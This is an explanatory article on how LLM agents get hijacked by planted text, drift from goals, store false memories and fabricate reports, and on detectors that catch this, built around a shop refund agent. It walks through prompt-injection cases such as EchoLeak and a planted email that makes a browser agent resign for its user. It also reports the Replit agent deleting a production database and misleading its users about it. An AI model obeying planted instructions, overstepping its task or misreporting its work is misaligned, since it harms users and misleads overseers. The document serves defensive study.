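# Detecting manipulated goals and hallucinated actions in LLM agents that cannot be patched after release

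## How LLM agents act and what can be changed after release

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop until the task ends. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Companies use agents to write code, fill in web forms, answer mail and update business records. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed scripts because the model works out for itself how to achieve what the user wants. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires that people check on the system much less often than it acts. A reader can usually catch a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account may have already made a payment based on the same error.

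LLM agents can adopt a goal that an outsider planted, act on things that do not exist, report work that never happened, or rely on another component without good reason. Once an agent is in use, often nobody can remove the cause of these failures, or the people who notice them are not the people who can. This makes detection especially important. This section begins with how an agent works and which of its parts can still be changed after release.

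### The agent loop

Engineers usually split an agent into the model and the harness, meaning all the software around the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, use a list of seven harness responsibilities: the environment where actions run, the tool interface, context and memory, the control of the loop itself, logging, verification, and permissions. (Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and environment separately. The wider sense applies below.)

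An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools, which read the inbox, look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would follow almost the same steps.

1. Task. The email arrives and starts a run. Nobody has to press a button: of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, six can start on an event such as a new email and then work with no human involvement.
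2. Model input. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the customer's message. In Codex each item carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.
3. Proposed tool call. The model produces either a final message or a structured request for the harness to do something, here to look up order 4417. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes tool calling as the step that converts free-form suggestions into calls a machine can execute.
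4. Execution. The harness runs the call, or refuses to. Jin (2026), in *Agentao*, builds a whole harness around this division, in which the model only proposes and the host software authorises.
5. Result. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt: the order exists, it shipped last week, it cost $38.
6. Next step. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which now requests a refund, and after that a reply to the customer. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

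A run's trajectory is the full, ordered record of its task, actions and results. Two features of the loop cause much of the trouble discussed later. First, the model receives all its information as text in one prompt, including the shop's instructions and the stranger's email, and current models do not reliably keep the two apart. Second, the model signals that the work is done by writing more text. In Bolin's example, the closing message states that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The basic loop has no step that compares such a message with the earlier tool results.

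Memory enters at the second step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so later steps may rely on a condensed account of a result instead of the full result. Many agents also keep long-term memory. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, lists summaries, retrieved documents and stored outputs among the things an agent can reuse in later tasks. For example, a note the refund agent saved in March about what a customer is entitled to can affect a payment in June.

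Messages from other agents enter at the same point. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) models each agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory, and a multi-agent system as several such agents, each specialised in particular applications. The shop might have a second agent that screens requests for fraud and passes on its verdict. Much of this communication now uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Staufer and colleagues found support for MCP in 20 of their 30 agents and for A2A in six. The receiving model gets tool outputs, old memories and messages from other agents as text in its prompt.

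### Four ways the refund agent can fail

Each failure has a simple form in the shop.

- Goal manipulation is a change in what the agent pursues, caused by someone else's text: an email contains instructions meant for the agent, and the agent starts refunding orders that the sender never placed.
- A hallucinated action assumes something false about the environment, the tools or the agent's permissions: the agent requests a refund on an order number that appears in no email and no lookup.
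- A fabricated report describes an action or result that the record does not contain: the agent writes to the customer that the money is on its way, and the trajectory holds no refund.
- In a trust failure, one component acts on another's message, tool description or memory without grounds to rely on it: the refund agent pays because a message reads "approved", though nothing shows that the fraud check ever ran.

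Attackers usually manipulate an agent's goals through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat only as data. One failure can also lead to another. Syed and colleagues describe a hallucination that leads to a wrong tool call and then affects later steps. In the shop, a made-up order number could be saved to memory, where the fraud agent would read it and treat it as fact.

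Security practitioners have a common vocabulary for some of these problems. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for ranking software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its first category, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), covers goal manipulation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Trust failures fall under Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), which covers tools and outside agents that the system loads while running.

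Hallucinated actions and fabricated reports have no category of their own, but they appear in the examples for other categories. Sotiropoulos illustrates Cascading Failures (ASI08) with a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sends an alert that leads other agents to shut systems down. The example for Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) is an assistant that falsely claims a supplier payment has passed its policy checks. The best-known case, listed under Rogue Agents (ASI10), comes from the coding platform Replit, where an agent carried out a maintenance task that nobody had set, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

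The gap probably exists because the list came out of security work, which focuses on what an attacker can do. OWASP's separate 2025 list for LLM applications does include misinformation. Still, a team that used the agentic list as its detection checklist would cover manipulation well but could miss an agent that invents a refund without an attacker's involvement.

### What can still change, and in whose hands

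Five layers of an agent might change after release: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine its behaviour), the system instructions, the harness, the permissions, and any monitor that watches the runs. Different organisations usually control these layers. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, separates the providers who supply weights from the integrators who build prompts and tools, the deployers who set policy and run the system, and the overseers who review it. None of these groups sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that sells an agent typically cannot change the weights. They describe an agent made with a business platform, such as HubSpot's, as a "joint product" of the platform and the customer, with neither able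 to inspect everything the other put in.

The table sets out who can change each layer in three common arrangements.

| Layer | Developer hosts the agent | Customer runs the agent, model stays hosted | Customer has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider, for all users at once | Model provider; the customer can only switch models | Customer; the original developer can only publish a new version |
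| System instructions | Developer, with room for customer additions | Customer, beneath the provider's own | Customer |
| Harness | Developer | Customer, by editing it or installing an update | Customer |
| Permissions | Developer sets the range, customer grants within it | Customer | Customer |
| Monitor | Developer | Customer; the provider sees only traffic to the model | Customer, who can also switch it off |

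The columns overlap in real products. Staufer and colleagues counted 23 agents that are fully closed and seven with an open harness, so a customer who runs an agent may have no way to edit it. Control of a single prompt can also be split. Bolin explains that when Codex calls OpenAI's servers, the server controls the system message, while the software on the user's machine supplies the tools and further instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts, places the user's own instructions at the bottom of this hierarchy, below others that the user can't read or change. Permissions are often the layer that a customer can change most easily. Anthropic's apps let users always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. The shop could use such settings to allow every order lookup and require a person to confirm every refund.

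Released models differ in how easily they can be patched. A hosted model is the easiest case, because its provider can replace it for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

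One step along, the weights stay fixed but the rest can move, and this leaves more room than one might expect. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, improved agents built on frozen models by changing only the harness, in tests with 18 open-weight models across eight environments. Chen and colleagues wrote software that diagnoses failed trajectories and repairs the harness accordingly; it raised performance on four benchmarks by 6.3% to 18.4% over the original harnesses. They also went through about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classed 45.3% as harness-related. (Those records are issues, code changes and release notes, so the figure is evidence of where maintainers spend their effort and only loosely of where faults lie.)

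A harness change amounts to a patch only if the cause of the failure is in the harness. Suppose the shop's harness drops the error message when a payment fails, so the model tells the customer that the payment succeeded. Restoring the message removes the cause. But if the model follows instructions it finds in emails, the cause is in the model. A $50 cap on refunds would limit the loss, but the model would still follow such instructions.

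When the customer runs the harness, an available fix may not reach the agent until someone installs it. The agent can also change without the customer's request, because a provider can update a hosted model while the harness stays the same. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a study of agents for credit decisions, Akhtyamov (2026) would let a bank change only the harness, because each edit produces a readable diff that a supervisor can review. Akhtyamov concedes that this design does not prevent the provider from updating the model. Keeping behaviour stable would require, among other things, fixed model versions and regular tests with a fixed set of prompts.

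Model weights are hardest to change after release when users can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, the existing copies would keep working. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version helps only where users choose to adopt it. The developer also cannot see how people use the model or stop them from removing any filter or monitor that came with it.

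But downloading the weights gives the shop more control, because it now controls all five layers. It can even retrain the model, though at some risk. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. An owner with enough skill and money may be able to patch an agent that its developer no longer can, although such repairs often fall short.

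### Measuring a monitor

A monitor is a separate process that reads a run and raises an alarm if the run appears to have gone wrong. It can be useful even when no other layer can be changed, provided its alarms are reliable, and three figures measure how reliable they are. Suppose the shop's monitor reads 1,000 runs, and staff then check them all by hand and find that 50 went wrong.

| | Failed runs | Healthy runs | Total |
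|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures on which the monitor raises an alarm (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs on which it raises one (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms raised on real failures (40 of 135, or about 30%).

Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had failed, the monitor, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would have produced 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. Staff would have to check roughly thirteen alarms to find one real problem. If half the runs in a test set are failures, a monitor's precision will look far better in testing than it will be in the shop.

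A low false-alarm rate is weak evidence on its own that a monitor works, as a simulation by Akhtyamov illustrates. A compliance check flagged suspicious credit cases, the rule behind it changed, and an automatic process then adjusted the check. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw false flags immediately but rarely saw a miss. When the process accepted any adjustment that reduced the visible errors, 49 of 90 runs ended with the check missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 79.7% on average, while its false-alarm rate matched that of the correct rule. The simulation involved no language model, but the same problem affects any monitor that staff tune by reviewing its alarms. They will learn of the misses only if somebody also samples the runs that raised no alarm.

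## How inputs change an agent's goal

An LLM agent's goal is usually a few sentences in the same prompt as the emails and tool results it reads. In the basic agent loop, no separate component stores the goal and checks the agent's actions against it. If later text leads the model to pursue something else, the goal has in effect changed, even though nobody edited the instructions.

### One sequence of tokens

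A model reads its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this is a security problem by comparing it with SQL injection, an older one.

In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. Inside an LLM, however, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden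 a line telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text to continue from, and nothing in its design forces it to treat the candidate's line as mere information.

The harness assembles the prompt, so it can distinguish the shop's text from a stranger's. But it can pass this distinction to the model only by adding more tokens, such as the role labels in Codex, which providers train their models to respect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well this works inside the model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text under five different role labels, so that the probes would pick up only the label's effect. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is how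 an email or web page normally reaches an agent. Across four models, the probes still rated the relabelled text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's message and never more than 20% likely to be tool output, so the label alone did not determine which role the probes detected.

These internal readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as a user's message, and 70% of the time when it registered most. So the labels leave some trace in the model, but the way a text sounds can override them. An email that reads like a request from the shop's owner may get the owner's authority. (The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might keep roles apart better.)

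Training helps against familiar attacks. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested obeyed an ordinary planted command in at most 2% of runs, though one did so in 26%. The researchers attribute this resistance to the models recognising known attack patterns. That explanation is part of the dispute over whether prompt injection is fully fixable.

David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using. On this view, a designer should assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can do whatever the agent's tools allow. For the shop, that means the attacker could look up any order, refund it and write to any customer.

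### A manipulated refund run

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a cracked kettle, order 4417. Customers write their own delivery notes, and this customer's note contains a paragraph that looks like an internal notice. It claims that the shop has recalled a batch of kettles and still owes refunds on twelve other orders. Those orders belong to the customer's friends, whose kettles work.

| Step | What the agent does | How the step looks on its own |
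|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email about order 4417 | The assigned task |
| 2 | Looks up the order and receives the planted note with it | A routine lookup |
| 3 | Plans to refund the recalled batch as well | Plausible, since shops do recall products |
| 4 | Looks up the first of the twelve orders | A routine lookup |
| 5 | Refunds $38 | A valid order, below the $50 cap |
| 6 | Repeats steps 4 and 5 for the other eleven | The same, eleven times |
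| 7 | Refunds order 4417 and replies to the customer | The assigned task, done correctly |

After step 3 the agent performs the wrong task competently. Every order exists, every refund is within the agent's permissions, every tool call succeeds, and the final reply is accurate. The problem becomes visible only when somebody compares the email that started the run, which was about one kettle, with the thirteen refunds the agent issued.

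The changed goal lasts because the harness sends the whole prompt back to the model at each step, and the prompt now contains the model's own plan and a growing list of refunds consistent with it. Ye and colleagues note that models are supposed to trust text labelled as their own output and continue from it. Removing the delivery note after step 3 might therefore achieve little, because the plan would still be in the prompt.

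### One bad answer and a replaced task

Planted text can also do all its damage in a single output, as in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that OWASP uses to illustrate goal hijacking. An outsider sends an employee an email containing the planted text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot draws on the email and internal files, and its answer passes confidential data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

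Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). EchoLeak is evidence that a widely used product was open to this kind of manipulation, but Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

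OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which planted text replaced the whole task of an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The testers put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf, without ever writing the out-of-office reply.

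OpenAI chose to publish this demonstration and gave no success rate, so it shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often. OpenAI also reports that its testing produced harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier work of this kind had triggered a particular phrase or one unintended tool call. A filter that looks for a single bad output would be better at catching those earlier failures than a long sequence of ordinary-looking actions. OpenAI responded by training a new model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

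### When the goal outlives the run

A plan normally disappears when the run ends, but a stored memory can bring the planted goal back. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents retrieve long-term memories in later sessions without verifying where they came from. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as a preference and apply it to every future invoice, even when the email is no longer in the prompt.

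In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described an example from a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant picks up a false fact from a web page and repeats it a month later. According to the article, researchers had already demonstrated the problem in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, imagines a travel assistant that reads hidden text naming a fake company as the official emergency booking provider, and recommends that company when the user's flight is cancelled. The accompanying simulation is a short program that uses fixed rules in place of the language model, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how any real assistant behaves.

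Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Hidden in Memory*. They tested six commercial and open-weight models, measuring separately whether an assistant stored a false memory from a document, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. The models differed most in whether they stored the memory. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false memories about actions the agent should take in 91.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.5%. The table gives the range across the six models for the later stages, again for memories about actions.

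| | Later task related to the memory | Later task unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Session retrieved the stored memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent acted on it, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Whole sequence succeeded, from document to action | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 60–89% figure, which excludes every case where the first two stages failed. The bottom row better reflects the overall risk, and its range is wide mainly because some models rarely store the memory. The difference between the two columns matters for monitoring an agent because a planted memory can persist through many unrelated runs with no visible effect. When it does surface, it tends to resemble a useful preference, and the agent can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

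Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the public web versions of these assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The results confirm that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show how common it is, because the test left out attacks that had failed earlier.

An agent can also copy a planted memory into other entries. Yang and colleagues planted an instruction in a single tool result and followed it through sequences of later sessions with five memory systems. All five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. The researchers distinguish persistence, where a later session retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where the agent writes the planted content into new entries or rewrites harmless ones to include it. If the refund agent saved the false recall notice in March and then saved a summary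 of the refunds it had made as a result, deleting the notice would leave the summary in place.

Some companies already try this for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites with hidden instructions for a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but it is unknown how many of them worked.

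### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its goal when nobody has tried to hijack it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The simulation offered profitable but polluting stocks and clean but less profitable ones, so every purchase favoured either profit or low emissions at the expense of the other.

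The main score compares a calm baseline run with a test run. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift away from the goal, and 1 is the maximum. A second score measures drift through inaction, when an agent keeps stocks it should have sold. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

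In one set of tests, agents received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the competing goal over 30 simulated quarters, but none directly instructed them to change their goal. With a plain system prompt, final drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt, which stated that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal, almost eliminated the drift.

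That prompt was not enough in a second set of tests, where the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases matched the emissions goal in all 240 runs, for a drift score of zero. But after the longest phase, 64 quarters, and with emails and news that again favored profit, it scored 0.72 for inaction because it kept many stocks that conflicted with that goal.

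The switching tests without persuasive emails isolate drift better than the tests with them. The emails contained no commands, but they were someone else's text and changed what the agent pursued, so those runs are close to manipulation. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially without the emails too.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own earlier actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples, as though the model were copying its apparent past behavior. They call this result suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In another test, they cleared the agent's context but left its portfolio unchanged, and longer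 temporary phases no longer increased drift.

Newer models do better on the original test, but many can inherit drift from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure from emails and news, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which it had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction or failed to recover fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the settings. The shop could have this problem if a cheap model handled the start of a long case and passed the full transcript to a better one.

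The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need, most models recovered after taking over. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may explain the difference. They also found that vague instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Both studies gave agents a choice between two clearly opposed goals, which few real jobs do.

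### Why drift and manipulation look alike in a log

Unlike drift, manipulation by definition starts with someone else's text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift in agents with long-term memory as building up over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step, in contrast to a discrete attack. This suggests that one way to tell them apart is to look for an input after which the agent's behaviour changed.

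The test works on the refund run above because the delivery note is in the trajectory and the plan changes right after it. It is less useful when the planted text arrived in an earlier run. The current trajectory then contains only a remembered preference, which may look the same as one the user expressed. The harness may also have condensed the conversation and dropped the original wording. Someone who sends many mild messages over several weeks, like the stakeholders in the trading simulation, can produce a gradual change with no obvious turning point. The survey's description of drift includes exposure to "adversarially biased environments", so the two terms partly overlap.

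Asking an agent about its goal may not show whether it is still pursuing the assigned one. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run, the answers broadly matched the drift scores, and the models that drifted most often named a mixed or competing goal. But Menon and colleagues found that several newer models identified the correct goal and still failed to act on it. Detectors therefore have to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task, whatever goal it reports.

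Once somebody has noticed the problem, the remedy depends on the cause. A drifted agent may recover if the shop restarts it with an empty context and clearer instructions. If the cause is a planted memory, the restarted agent will seem fine until it retrieves the entry again during a related task.

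## Detecting that an agent has left its task

Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task is difficult because a competent agent constantly takes steps nobody requested. When a customer emails a shop about a cracked kettle, the shop's agent might look up the order and check the delivery date, though the customer asked for neither. A detector that flagged every unrequested step would flag every run.

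### Refinement or departure

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) call legitimate unrequested steps "task refinement". Their example is a cooking assistant whose user wants a recipe and the ingredients for it. Searching recipes, checking the pantry and ordering the missing food all serve that request. If the assistant also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends one, it has made a purchase the user never authorised.

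The same action can be a refinement of the task in one run and a departure from it in another. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, gives the example of deleting database records, which is correct if the user asked the agent to clean up test data, even though it looks alarming. An agent may also have permission to read customer records and send email, but leak data by doing one after the other. Errico adds a category for actions that can't be judged from the context, which wait until more information or a person is available. If an agent asked to refund a kettle also tries to refund the return postage, the second refund might belong in this category.

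Siu and colleagues count an action as secure only if four properties hold. The table applies them to the earlier run in which a delivery note on order 4417 led the agent to refund twelve other orders.

| Property | What has to hold | The manipulated refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The run as a whole pursues an objective the user authorised | Fails once the agent starts working through unrelated orders |
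| Action alignment | Each action serves that objective | Fails for the twelve other orders, holds for order 4417 |
| Source authorisation | The instructions behind an action come from someone entitled to give them | Fails, because a customer wrote the delivery note |
| Data isolation | Information goes only to recipients with permission to have it | Holds, because the reply mentions only the kettle |

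Siu and colleagues count a case as indirect prompt injection only if it breaks both source authorisation (the instruction came from an unauthorised source) and task alignment (the resulting action does not serve the task). Drift without an attacker breaks only task alignment. The shop needs the task-alignment condition because nearly every run starts with a stranger's text. A customer's email can legitimately cause a refund, so if the shop banned outside text from causing any action, it could not pay refunds.

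The framework is inconsistent about outside text that changes only a detail of a legitimate action. In one example, a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards the assistant should use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the payment serves the task. But their combined formula requires every action to serve the task and allows an unauthorised source whenever the action does, so the source condition can never fail on its own. A shop would want the stricter version from the example, since the choice of card determines who gets the money.

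Checking the properties exactly would require knowing which inputs caused each action, where those inputs came from and what objective the action serves. Siu and colleagues treat these as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, and they describe identifying which inputs caused an action as an open research problem. Most of the detectors below approximate the check on objectives by testing whether an action serves the task.

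### Judges that compare actions with the request

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source security toolkit LlamaFirewall, uses an LLM judge, meaning a language model that assesses another model's actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) explain in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that the judge receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. In the version they tested, the judge receives the name and arguments of each tool call but not the tool's output, so it never reads the planted text. If it flags any step, the whole run counts as hijacked. In the kettle run, the first refund on another order should stand out, because the email mentions only one order.

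Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's released prompt on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some tool outputs contain planted instructions. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B as judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of 2,294 hijacked runs and 17.3% of 392 benign ones. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge instead barely changed the share of hijacked runs flagged, at 88.3%, but reduced false alarms to 3.8% of benign runs.

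*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to individual instructions. A language model extracts every instruction from each message, including the agent's own plans and the tool outputs. It then scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each user goal and adds up that instruction's scores. A total of zero means the instruction serves none of the user's goals.

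Task Shield can give a tool call an intermediate score if it helps with the user's goal without completing it. If a user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files gets a medium score because it is a reasonable attempt to find the budget. Emailing Bob fails if the user asked for an email to Alice. When a tool call fails this check, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's goals so that the agent can still finish the task.

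On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. This isn't the same as recall. Some attacks fail because the agent ignores them, so the success rate alone cannot show how many hijacked runs the shield recognised. Jia and colleagues report no false-alarm rate either. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 73.20% of its tasks with the shield and 69.07% without it, which suggests that false alarms rarely ruined a healthy run. (They ran each task once, so small differences may be chance.)

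In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, with a checklist for their parameters, before the agent reads any outside text. For the kettle, the list might be to look up order 4417, refund it and reply. The system compares later calls with this plan but allows some deviation, because no plan foresees everything. Unplanned calls that only read data are allowed. If an unplanned call would change data or affect a third party, a language model checks whether it fits the original request, and if it doesn't, the user has to approve it. The lookups of the other twelve orders would pass, but refunding any of them would require a check.

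With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced attack success from 30.7% to 1.4%. This again measures the whole defence and does not give recall for detection alone. The tests treated every request for the user's approval as a refusal, so they also do not show how often a real user would be asked for approval.

### Running the agent without the request

A hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text and hardly at all on what the user wanted. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running each step twice.

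1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. The same model receives the tool outputs so far with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. The prompt might tell it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions there.
3. MELON stores every call from this second run, because without a user's task to do first, the model may reach the planted task several steps earlier.
4. Software converts each call into a short description and then into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a proposed call and a stored one have a cosine similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

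In the kettle example, the second run would contain the order record and its delivery note but no complaint about a kettle. If the model still proposed refunds on the twelve other orders, those calls would match the ones in the first run. The first run's refund on order 4417 would have no match, because the order record contains no request for it.

Zhu and colleagues measured MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. MELON raised an alarm on nine of them (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not detection errors. The warning about the request is fair, but MELON still interrupted tasks that contained no attack.

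The refund agent could have the same problem, depending on how it receives the customer's email. If the harness supplies the email as the request, MELON removes it from the second run and the comparison works. If the agent fetches the email with its inbox tool, the email remains among the tool outputs, so the second run would also propose the kettle refund and an ordinary run would look hijacked.

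MELON reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24% across four kinds of attack, though Zhu and colleagues do not report recall. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.41% to 68.04% and roughly doubled the number of model calls.

"Provable" in the paper's full title refers to a variant of the defence that averages the similarity over many neutral prompts. For healthy runs, the probability of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where n is the number of prompts, θ the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity. With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, this bound is about 0.0003. The paper gives 0.00018, which appears to be an error. The bound assumes that the comparisons err independently, which is doubtful because one model reads the same tool outputs every time and could repeat the same mistake.

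### A stored profile of the agent's purpose

All of these methods treat the user's request as legitimate, but the refund agent's requests come from strangers. If a customer asked it to write a poem or reveal another buyer's address, it could leave its task and still do exactly what the customer asked. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, therefore compares an agent's behaviour with a lasting description of its purpose.

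A language model writes this Intent Profile once, from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, followed by the role description and then the developer's configuration. The profile has five parts: purpose, permitted tasks, conditions on each tool, limits on data, and prohibited behaviour. The shop's profile might allow the agent to handle refunds only for the customer who wrote in. Copty and colleagues define drift as at least one action that conflicts with the profile, so an attack that the agent ignores does not count as drift.

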